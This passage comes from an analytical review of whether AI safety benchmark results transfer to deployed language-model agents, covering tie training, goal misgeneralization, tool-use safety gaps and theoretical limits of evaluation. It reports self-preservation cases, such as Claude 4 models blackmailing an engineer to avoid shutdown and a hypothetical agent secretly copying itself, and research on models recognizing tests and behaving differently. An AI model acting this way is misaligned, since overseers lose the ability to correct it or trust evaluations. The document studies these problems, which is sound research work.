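The theorems cover models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features and change little during training. A language model can also change how it represents features, so the exact formula may not hold for it. Moya and colleagues expect the method to apply more widely because the same pattern appeared in the neural network and in Llama, which fall outside the theory's conditions. The ties in the Llama experiment were also only approximate, so developers would not need exact ones. Other researchers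 have also reported that models in deployed systems rely on length, formatting and agreement with the user.

A developer who suspects particular features could make ties by rewriting an answer to change its length or format but not its content. A developer who doesn't suspect any particular feature could pair answers written for other prompts, which would vary many features at once. Moya and colleagues have not shown that either approach works at scale. They leave tests on natural preference data and frontier models to future work, along with comparisons with other remedies such as distributionally robust optimization, the family that includes group DRO.

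Tie training also requires someone to decide which answers are equally good. A commenter on the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* pointed out that a developer can see only whether an answer looks good, either at a glance or after careful checking. The person who replied conceded that tie training cannot make a model better than careful checking can judge, but said it can make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance. If even careful reviewers miss a certain kind of special-cased program, they will label it a tie with an honest one, and the training will teach the model to be indifferent between them.

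Some evidence comes from data in which nobody planted a correlation. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained a model to prefer reference answers over its own. About two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference mainly in style, such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO did not improve the model's accuracy, and they attribute this to training against correct answers because of their style.

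They used a second language model to find the pairs that differed only in style. They then reversed the preference in these pairs, rather than labelling them at random, and weighted them so that the average push towards either style was zero. If one third of the pairs contain a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of one half. This version did improve accuracy. The result suggests that mean differences matter in data that resemble real training data. However, the experiment used factual questions and a remedy other than tie training, so it provides little evidence about whether tie training would change an agent's goals.

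### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between its two answers. In *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up released in October, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the ties on which a model trained without them shows the strongest preference. In log-linear models, where the calculation's assumptions hold, they could also calculate in advance how much each tie would reduce reliance on spurious features, with a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

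The language-model experiments used a new version of the hotel task with a weaker correlation and added a second model, Qwen3-4B. The next table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed.

| Model | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.7% | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |

They also inserted blue diamond emojis into real answers from a safety dataset, usually putting more in the safe answer than in the unsafe one. When the emoji pattern was reversed, Llama preferred the safe answer 59.3% of the time after training with 500 random ties and 68.4% after training with 500 selected ties. This task is a little closer to practice because the answers are real, but the researchers still planted the spurious feature. Using all 2,000 ties reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% when the emoji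 pattern matched the one in training.

Ties raised accuracy for both models on both tasks, but by different amounts. On the hotel task, the 500 random ties raised accuracy by 44 points for Llama and by less than 15 for Qwen, though the Qwen figures come from a single run. Llama's accuracy without ties also varied, from 64% on the first hotel task's reversed test to 30.5% on the second, even though the planted correlation was weaker in the second. For Premise 3, these results support predicting that ties will help another language model with a known spurious feature, but not how much they will help.

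Moya and colleagues also point out in the follow-up that accuracy with the correlation reversed can rise because a model has learned the opposite shortcut. They therefore added tests with the correlation removed, and measured reliance on spurious features directly by how strongly a model prefers one of two answers that differ only in those features. Models trained from the start on a mixture of ordinary pairs and ties improved on all of these measures.

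The measures disagreed when the researchers further trained a Llama model that had already learned the shortcut. With all 2,000 ties, its accuracy on the hotel task with the correlation removed rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but its measured reliance also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Starting afresh gave 95.8% accuracy and a reliance of 0.48. Part of the rise in reliance may have come from further training strengthening all of the model's preferences, since this measure depends on the absolute size of the spurious weights, while accuracy depends on the balance between causal and spurious weights. Either way, a developer who wants to repair an existing model should not expect further training to match the results of starting afresh.

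### A language-model agent and a useless key

In the hotel and emoji tasks, a model only compares two answers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it showed no sign of favouring a direction. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance.

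The model was less reliable when the grid contained an irrelevant object. It solved every grid in which it had to fetch a key to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its few unnecessary moves in these grids, 75% went towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% expected from a model with no preference if nothing else about the layout favoured one path.

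The key did little harm. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of the grids without a door. In the two-path grids, it succeeded 71.4% of the time with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could be due to chance.

This behaviour resembles that of the keys-and-chests agents, but those agents had learned from rewards to value keys. Arghal and colleagues did not train GPT-OSS-20B on the task, and their prompt explained what keys and doors do. The model may have taken the explanation as a hint that it should fetch the key, or it may have learned from text about games that keys are usually worth having. Nobody can say whether this is goal misgeneralization without knowing what the model's earlier training rewarded.

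The difficulty for Premise 3 is that a language-model agent can have associations from sources that a confound benchmark does not control. In the hotel task, the researchers planted the correlation in the preference data and built ties to counter it. An agent's attraction to keys could instead come from pretraining or the prompt, and the hotel results do not show whether tie training would weaken it in either case. A selection diagram for training methods would need to include these sources as additional causes of reliance, each with its own S-node.

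### Training on the test and training on advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares success on one test with behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

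The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas, which had surprisingly little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better. A third approach used ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, so the AI is never tempted and uses no tools.

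| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists and explains why | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did about equally well on the test but differed in a broader set of automated audits. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of them. They saw a similar difference between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved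 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

The advice differed more from the test than the artificial dilemmas did, but it was also more carefully written. The comparison therefore cannot show whether training on advice worked better because of the different situations, the better explanations, or both. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour in the three scenarios was 19%. The audits are also tests, so they do not show how the models behave in deployment.

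Other results support the idea that training can carry over to quite different situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training also improved behaviour in the agent scenarios, even though the tools were not useful in the chats.

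Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in coverage was the main cause of the original problem, because the model had seen few examples of how to behave as an agent and fell back on patterns from its pretraining. This resembles a failure of overlap. The advice data contained no agent tasks, so the model must have generalized from chats to actions. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that such methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it.

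Two kinds of training had almost the same effect on one test but different effects on another. This result is important for Premise 3 because a developer could not have told from the first test's score which kind would carry over. This is a particular problem when the training data resemble the test, as they did in the tie-training experiments, where the ties varied the same hotel details and emojis whose correlations the researchers later removed or reversed. According to the theory, ties directly reduce the weight only on features that vary within them, so success on these tests does not show how a model would respond to a spurious feature that its ties never varied.

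## Differences between benchmark and deployment that defeat the inference

Confound benchmarks differ from deployment in several ways that weaken the transfer argument to different degrees. For example, developers rarely know which features an agent's training data failed to vary. Some differences change only the size of a method's effect, so the benchmark still identifies the better of two methods. Others can reverse the ranking. With the most serious differences, the benchmark results would be the same whether or not the method helped in deployment, so they can't show whether it does. A few differences appear twice in the table because their consequence depends on a further condition.

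| Consequence | Difference | Measurement that would correct for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the size | Tasks have many steps, with independent errors | The number of steps |
| Changes only the size | Developers picked the method with the luckiest score | A fresh set of test runs |
| Can reverse a ranking | Several known shortcuts instead of one | Tests that break each correlation separately, and how often each breaks in use |
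| Can reverse a ranking | A pretrained model instead of one trained from scratch | The same comparison on the pretrained model |
| Can reverse a ranking | One error makes the next more likely | Whole tasks in a realistic simulation |
| Can reverse a ranking | Instructions and software set the goal at run time | Tests on a sample of the setups in use |
| Can reverse a ranking | Developers built the method around the benchmark's shortcut | A benchmark with a shortcut they did not know about |
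| Leaves the effect undetermined | Shortcuts that nobody has named | None, unless someone can limit their combined strength |
| Leaves the effect undetermined | Actions that the benchmark does not offer | Tests that offer those actions safely |
| Leaves the effect undetermined | Tests that the model always recognizes | Observations of real use, or tests it cannot recognize |

### Several shortcuts instead of one

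Waterbirds has one planted shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a benchmark with two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of cars have a matching background and, independently, 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car.

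They then gave several training methods labels for the background but not for the object. The table shows how many percentage points lower each method's accuracy was on unusual images than its average on the training mix. A negative number means the method was more accurate on the unusual images.

| Method | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
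| Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| DFR | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| SUBG | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| DI | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |

A test that changed only backgrounds, as Waterbirds does, would rank these methods in almost the opposite order to a test that changed only objects. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO gained 8.6 points of accuracy on unusual backgrounds and lost 17.4 on unusual objects. Counting only these two kinds of images, it would improve overall accuracy only where unusual backgrounds were at least twice as common as unusual objects. With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO reduced all three losses.

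Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a simple model in which the intended feature and the shortcuts add up to a score. Let *s_c* be the strength of the intended feature and *s_j* the strength of shortcut *j*. The model labels an image correctly when

$$s_c + \sum_{j\ \text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums cover only the shortcuts that training has not removed. Suppose the intended feature has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. An image with a usual background and an unusual object scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the model gets it right. If a method removes the background shortcut, the score falls to −0.5 and the model gets it wrong, because the background had been cancelling out the misleading object.

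The worst images, where both cues mislead, improve from −3.5 to −0.5. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups. Worst-group accuracy is the usual score on a confound benchmark, so the score may not show that loss.

Removing some shortcuts can greatly reduce accuracy where the remaining ones mislead. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted shortcuts. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points in the groups where only the other four misled. The drop was much smaller for a pretrained network on bird photographs with two planted shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled.

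In Alavi's model, a developer does not need to remove every shortcut, because every group is safe once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together. But to rely on this result, a developer must know how strong the unidentified shortcuts could be, and cannot tell from training data alone which features are stable. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found a similar limit in synthetic data, where penalties on a model's weights reduced reliance on a shortcut that correlated only with known concepts but failed when it correlated with unknown ones. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests check whether a model avoids a known shortcut, but not whether it has switched to another one.

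### A pretrained model instead of one trained from scratch

A network trained from scratch on a strongly confounded dataset may never learn the intended feature. Alavi trained a network on cat-and-dog images with four shortcuts, then retrained only its last layer to ignore them. Worst-group accuracy reached 19.0%, compared with 34.4% for group DRO. On the pretrained bird network, the same method reached 95.7%, compared with 85.6% for group DRO. The pretrained network already had features for recognizing birds, so its last layer only had to use them. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so pretraining may not fully explain the reversal. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing methods on the model they plan to deploy.

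Multimodal language models, which take both images and text, are further from the original benchmark. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt Waterbirds as a test of these models. The pasted pictures look artificial, so a model may make mistakes because of that rather than the background. The dataset was also designed to teach a shortcut during training, but people ask these models about images without first training them on it. Any shortcut must then come from pretraining, where group DRO would need group labels that nobody has.

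Three models tested on Waterbirds all did worse when the background did not match the bird. Llama correctly identified 71% of landbirds on land but 39% of those on water. LLaVA correctly identified 59% of waterbirds on water but 13% of those on land. Every image contained a bird pasted onto a background, so pasting alone does not easily explain these gaps, though mismatched scenes may look stranger than matched ones.

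A pretrained model can also pass an old benchmark while relying on other shortcuts. On CelebA, ordinary classifiers often recognized fewer than half of the blond men, while Qwen2-VL recognized over 96% without any training on the task. But Hosseini and colleagues found that on ordinary photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of objects when a strongly associated cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. They reported the cue with the largest gap for each object, which exaggerates the typical gap. Telling models about the cues in the prompt did not remove the problem.

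### Actions that change later inputs

If an agent's errors are as independent as a classifier's, a longer task makes failure more likely but does not change which method is better. Over 50 steps, an agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 39% chance of making at least one error, compared with 64% for an agent that errs on 2%.

The ranking can change if errors lead to more errors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite evidence that language models make more mistakes when their earlier responses contain some. Let *a* be the probability of an error after a correct step and *b* the probability after an error. Over a long task, the share of steps with errors approaches

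$$\frac{a}{a + 1 - b}$$

Suppose method A gives *a* = 1% and *b* = 80%, while method B gives 2% for both. Method A looks better on single questions, but its error rate over a long task is 4.8%, compared with 2% for method B.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) tested one remedy for shortcuts on photographs with misleading backgrounds and on simulated driving. Networks that learn to drive by imitation can end up copying their own previous actions, so a stopped car may never start again. On empty roads, the remedy raised the share of successful drives from 78.4% to 89.8% and cut timeouts from 20.0% to 8.6%. This is good evidence that a remedy for shortcuts can also work for a system that acts. In the same simulation, a cruder remedy gave the network only the key part of its input, without the rest of the driving history. This led to fewer timeouts than ordinary imitation but raised the share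 of drives that ended in a crash from 1.6% to 39.7%.

### Actions that only deployment offers

An agent with the right tool can make a bank transfer that a chatbot could only describe. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

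| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool call, requests it had refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |

Qwen was nearly the safest model in chat and by far the least safe with tools. Command R made the fewest unsafe calls, mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also named the tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a larger study, found that all six leading models sometimes refused a request in writing while carrying it out with a tool.

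These studies compare finished models, but *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) directly tested the effect of training by fine-tuning models on written refusals. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the training also reduced harmful tool calls while preserving at least 94.9% of harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%, and two other models stopped using tools even for harmless requests. Each case had only one training run, so these results show that transfer is possible but not how often to expect it.

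No one could have predicted from chat results alone which models would respond well. Chat benchmarks and deployments with tools lack overlap, since a benchmark without tools contains no tool calls from which to estimate an effect. Developers can add known tools to a test environment, but they cannot safely reproduce every action a real environment allows.

### Goals that arrive at run time

The task in Waterbirds is fixed by the labels, whereas an agent's task comes from its instructions, and the surrounding software determines what the model sees and can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use this difference to criticize safety tests in which a language model is given a description of a situation and asked what it would do. Such tests rely on the assumption that the model's answers match its behavior as an agent.

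In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that a company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. A real agent might instead find one email about the upgrade among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement and that copying was possible. The agent also has more actions available, gets feedback from what it does, and uses software that provides memory and prompts it to plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young apply the same criticism to alignment training, which mostly compares short written answers. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the size of the resulting gap is unknown.

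Changing only the system prompt can change how models compare. With a neutral system prompt in Gupta and colleagues' study, Gemma and Mistral both made unsafe tool calls on 25% of the requests they had refused in chat. With safety reminders in the prompt, the rate fell to 3% for Gemma but only to 23% for Mistral.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the general problem as

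$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where *B* is behaviour in deployment, *M* is the model, *S* is the software and prompts around it, and *C* is the context, including users and oversight. Two hospitals could use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions, but only one might require it to ask about allergies first. No test of the model alone can distinguish the two systems. In an experiment with three leading models, one prompt designed to help users check answers raised one model to the highest possible score for such help and had no effect on another.

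The argument shows that *M* does not fully determine *B*, but not how much *B* varies. In some cases it varies little. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested one OpenAI model on the same multiple-choice questions through ChatGPT's website and through the API. Accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points, although on one benchmark the direction of the difference reversed when web search was on. A developer can estimate this variation by testing a sample of setups, but other companies build many setups that the developer never sees.

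### Models that recognize a test

A language model might behave differently because it is being tested, which a bird classifier cannot do. *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, an article in The Decoder, describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which models recognized tests from clues such as formatting and artificial web pages. Some of the best models named the specific benchmark. The models also guessed "test" too often, so a model that behaves better when it suspects a test might sometimes behave better in real use too.

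An invented example shows how evaluation awareness could mislead a developer. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 30% of real tasks. It misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall rate is 2.8% in tests and 7.3% in real use. Method A eliminates misbehaviour when the model suspects a test, while method B reduces the rate when it doesn't from 10% to 7%. Method A looks slightly better in tests, at 2.0% against 2.2%, but is worse in real use, at 7.0% against 5.2%. If the model recognized every test, method B would have no effect on the test results.

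It is clearer that real models can recognize tests than that they behave this way. In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers edited its written reasoning to remove mentions of being tested, and decreased when they added them. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects on safety varied in both size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently, though its detailed analysis of behaviour covered a single model.

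Excluding the tests that a model says it recognizes would not reliably remove all the tests it recognizes, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six open-weight models that distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the signal barely predicted which answers showed any. The signal may partly reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts, so it does not prove that the models had hidden awareness. Heidari and colleagues also report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

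### Methods chosen for their benchmark scores

Researchers who try many methods and report the best one will usually overstate its effect, which is another winner's curse. If ten methods are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. The winner is still a reasonable choice if chance affects every score equally, but repeating the test with new training runs gives a fairer estimate of its effect.

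A larger problem arises when a method uses knowledge of the benchmark. Alavi tested a method that guesses which shortcut caused a model's mistakes, then trains the model on images with that shortcut altered. When the method could choose from edits that matched the benchmarks' own shortcuts, such as swapping backgrounds, it reached 93.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 86.3% for group DRO. When software had to generate the edits, it reached 80.0%, below group DRO. On UrbanCars, its score dropped from 94.1% to 72.0%.

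The method usually identified the right shortcut, but the edits it generated often failed to change it. Nobody has a list of correct edits in deployment, so the lower scores with generated edits better indicate what the method can do. Testing the method on a shortcut its developers don't know about would show this kind of dependence on prior knowledge.

### Whether larger and more varied training helps transfer

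Some differences could make deployed agents safer than benchmark models. Large models learn from far more varied data, which should break many accidental correlations, as varying the coin's position did in CoinRun.

Li and colleagues' results on photographs partly support this reply. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark, so they added a similar watermark to ordinary test images. This lowered a standard network's accuracy by 26.7 points, but a much larger model, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost only 3.1 points. Every model they tested was affected to some extent, and some larger datasets also contained watermarked cartons, so adding more data from the same source can preserve a correlation.

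The benefit also depended on how much of the network was retrained after pretraining. Li and colleagues compared networks of the same design. A network trained only on ImageNet lost 5.4 points when the background changed. A network pretrained on the 3.6 billion images lost 10.4 points if they retrained only its last layer for the task, but 4.4 points if they fine-tuned all of it.

Scale helps less with the problems specific to agents. Gupta and colleagues found that the gap between chat and tool use did not follow model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) examined 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use became stronger with size. The larger models that resist a watermark better may therefore also be harder to test.

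Even where scale does weaken shortcuts, it leaves less room for a method to improve the agent. If training at larger scale had already reduced an agent's failure rate to 5%, no method could lower it by more than 5 percentage points, however large its gain on a benchmark.

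## What observed behaviour can establish about an agent in a new environment

Premise 4 is that an agent's behaviour before deployment narrows down what it might do afterwards enough to check whether a method's effect has carried over. Evaluation awareness threatens this premise, but solving that problem would not be enough, because even an agent that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested can respond to a new situation in ways its past behaviour doesn't reveal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can infer in such a case.

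### An observer who sees only behaviour

Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent has an internal causal model, a set of functions like those behind a causal graph, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The model describes the agent's behaviour and need not match any particular part of its network. An observer sees the agent's situations, decisions and results, including the utility obtained, but not the model.

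They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its internal model correctly predicts the results of every decision *d* in the training environment:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

Here *V* stands for all the variables, and the hat marks the agent's own model. This assumption could be reasonable for an agent that learned by reinforcement in that environment and tried every decision there. Both assumptions make the observer's task easier, since a real agent may be less consistent and less accurate.

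Suppose someone changes the environment by fixing a variable at some value. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

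### A medical agent with two possible models

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, *d* = 0 and *d* = 1. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure *Z* is also 0 or 1. A hidden factor, such as fitness or attitude to health, influences both *Y* and *Z* and divides patients into five equally common types. The observer sees only how often each combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome occurs, not which type each patient is.

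Developers then consider using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The table shows the outcomes for each type in training, and what they would be with the second drug according to two internal models, P and Q. Each pair gives the outcome of treatment 0, then of treatment 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model P | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model Q |
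|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

Everything the observer has seen favours treatment 1. It works for 60% of patients in training, while treatment 0 works for 40%. Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half. An agent with model P would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, but an agent with model Q would choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure does not change, but disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen how those patients respond when their blood pressure is 1. More training data of the same kind would not help the observer tell the models apart, since both already match it exactly.

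### How the bounds arise

The observer can still put bounds on each treatment's expected utility. The training outcomes still apply to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Treatment 1 succeeded for all of them, which contributes 0.4 to its expected utility, and treatment 0 succeeded for half, which contributes 0.2. The other 60% could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6 to either treatment. The expected utility of treatment 1 therefore lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and that of treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8.

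Treatment 1's worst-case advantage over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's worst-case advantage over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other's worst-case advantage were above zero, so both remain possible. The observations did improve the bounds, which would both be −1 without them. But the bounds are tight, meaning that for each one, some model that fits the data reaches it, as model Q does for −0.4.

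Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general condition. Let *c* be what the agent observes when it decides, and *z* the value at which someone has fixed the variable. When the agent takes decision *d* in training, let *p_d* be how often the context is *c* and the variable happens to equal *z*, let *u_d* be the average utility in those cases, and let *w_d* be how often the variable has some other value. The observer can rule out decision *d\** if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies

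$$\frac{u_d\,p_d}{p_d+w_d} > \frac{u_{d^*}\,p_{d^*}+w_{d^*}}{p_{d^*}+w_{d^*}}$$

The left-hand side is the lowest expected utility *d* could have in the agent's model, and the right-hand side is the highest *d\** could have. Nobody has observed the cases that *w* counts with the variable at *z*, so the formula treats them as complete failures for *d* and complete successes for *d\**.

If the decision affects neither the context nor the variable, *p* and *w* are the same for every decision, and the condition simplifies to

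$$p\,(u_d-u_{d^*}) > w$$

Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the left side cannot exceed *p*, which is at most 1 − *w*. An observer can therefore rule out a decision only if the variable had its new value in more than half of training. In the medical example, with success rates of 100% and 50%, that share would have to exceed two thirds. These bounds resemble those of partial transportability, except that they apply to the agent's model of the world. They are discouraging for Premise 4, because goal misgeneralization usually appears in situations that were rare or absent in training, such as a level with the coin in a new place.

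Observed behaviour establishes even less when information about the change is vague. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, both bounds fall to −1 and past behaviour rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also consider a move to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. If the agent and the observer know this figure but not why it changed, the bounds for patients with that blood pressure are −0.55 and −1.

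### When the goal is uncertain too

So far the observer has known what the agent wants, so the uncertainty came entirely from its beliefs about cause and effect. Goal misgeneralization adds uncertainty about the goal. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical agent that pursues its own notion of health, *Y\**, instead of the biomarker *Y* that the observer records. They assume that when the biomarker is good, the agent's notion of health is also satisfied at least 90% of the time. The bounds then become

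$$0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82$$

With no assumption about how the two are related, both bounds are −1. A close relation in training does not change this by itself. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, but the bound for a level that put it elsewhere would still be −1.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* provides a companion result about goals. Let *U* be the training objective, *Ũ* another objective, and *S* the set of conditions under which the agent trains. Training is ambiguous between the two objectives if they have the same optimal policies, Π\*, under every training condition σ:

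$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde{U}) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

Suppose also that under some other condition, every optimal policy for *Ũ* does very badly on *U*. According to the paper's Lemma 1, if the training procedure may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses an agent that pursues *Ũ* perfectly everywhere. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for *U* in training, so the procedure may produce it. Under the other condition, it still pursues *Ũ* competently but does very badly on *U*.

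In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Reporting whether the code is correct and reporting what the engineer would say earn the same reward until the agent meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The lemma depends heavily on the assumption that training may produce any optimal agent. Real training favours some rules over others, and a method that succeeds on confound benchmarks is supposed to change which rules training favours. The lemma shows that perfect behaviour in ambiguous training is no evidence that such a method worked, but it does not show that the method fails. One good agent is not enough to show that the method worked either, since agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different goals.

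Removing the ambiguity does not ensure that an agent learns the intended goal. Under the definition, a single CoinRun level in 100,000 with the coin away from its usual position would remove it, but the minimax-regret experiments showed that ordinary training can still produce the wrong goal when such levels are rare.

Tests before deployment face a similar limit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two hypotheses about an agent behaviourally equivalent if they predict the same distribution of test results, and notes that such hypotheses can still predict different behaviour outside the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden internal condition that is rare in tests but common in deployment. Its lower bound on an evaluator's error is proportional to (1 − ε)^*m*, where ε is the chance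 that one test triggers the condition and *m* is the number of tests. If ε is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of never triggering the condition, and 30,000 tests have a 5% chance.

### Behaviour that depends only on what affects the payoff

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* gives a condition under which test results carry over to other presentations of the same problems. It calls behaviour portable if it depends only on *x*, the features of a situation that affect the payoff, and not on *z*, everything else about how the situation is presented. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses, *x* includes the sum and the consequences of refusing, while *z* includes whether the text calls the proposer "Participant 365" or "Employee 47".

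An agent that always does what its evaluator considers best must act the same way however a problem *x* is presented, as long as there is only one best way to act for each *x*. If its behaviour changed between two presentations of the same problem, it would have acted wrongly in at least one of them. When several actions are equally good, the agent could vary its choice without harm.

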